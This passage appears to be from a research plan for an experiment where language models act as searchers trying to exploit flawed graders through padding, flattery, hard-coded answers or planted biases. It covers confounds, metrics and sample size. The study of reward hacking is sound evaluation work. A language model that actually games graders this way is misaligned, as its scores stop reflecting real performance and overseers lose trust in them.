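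Another problem with using language models as the searchers is that their training data probably covered padding, flattery and hard-coded answers, so the group without a list isn't really uninformed. If the list made no difference, knowledge of common flaws could be useless, or the model could already have had it. The invented biases avoid this problem, but only because no real grader has them. A compromise would be to build new graders with planted flaws of kinds that nobody has described, and tell only some of the searchers which kinds to expect. That would measure how much a correct list helps, though not whether the usual list is correct for real graders.

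A few graders that are very hard to break can greatly raise the average time to the first exploit, so the results should also include the share broken after, for example, one, five and twenty tries.

The experiment would also have to be fairly large. Suppose that, within the allowed tries, searchers break 30% of graders without a list and 50% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need to attack about 90 graders, or somewhat fewer if both groups attacked the same ones. Ninety tasks that share one scoring program wouldn't count as 90 graders.
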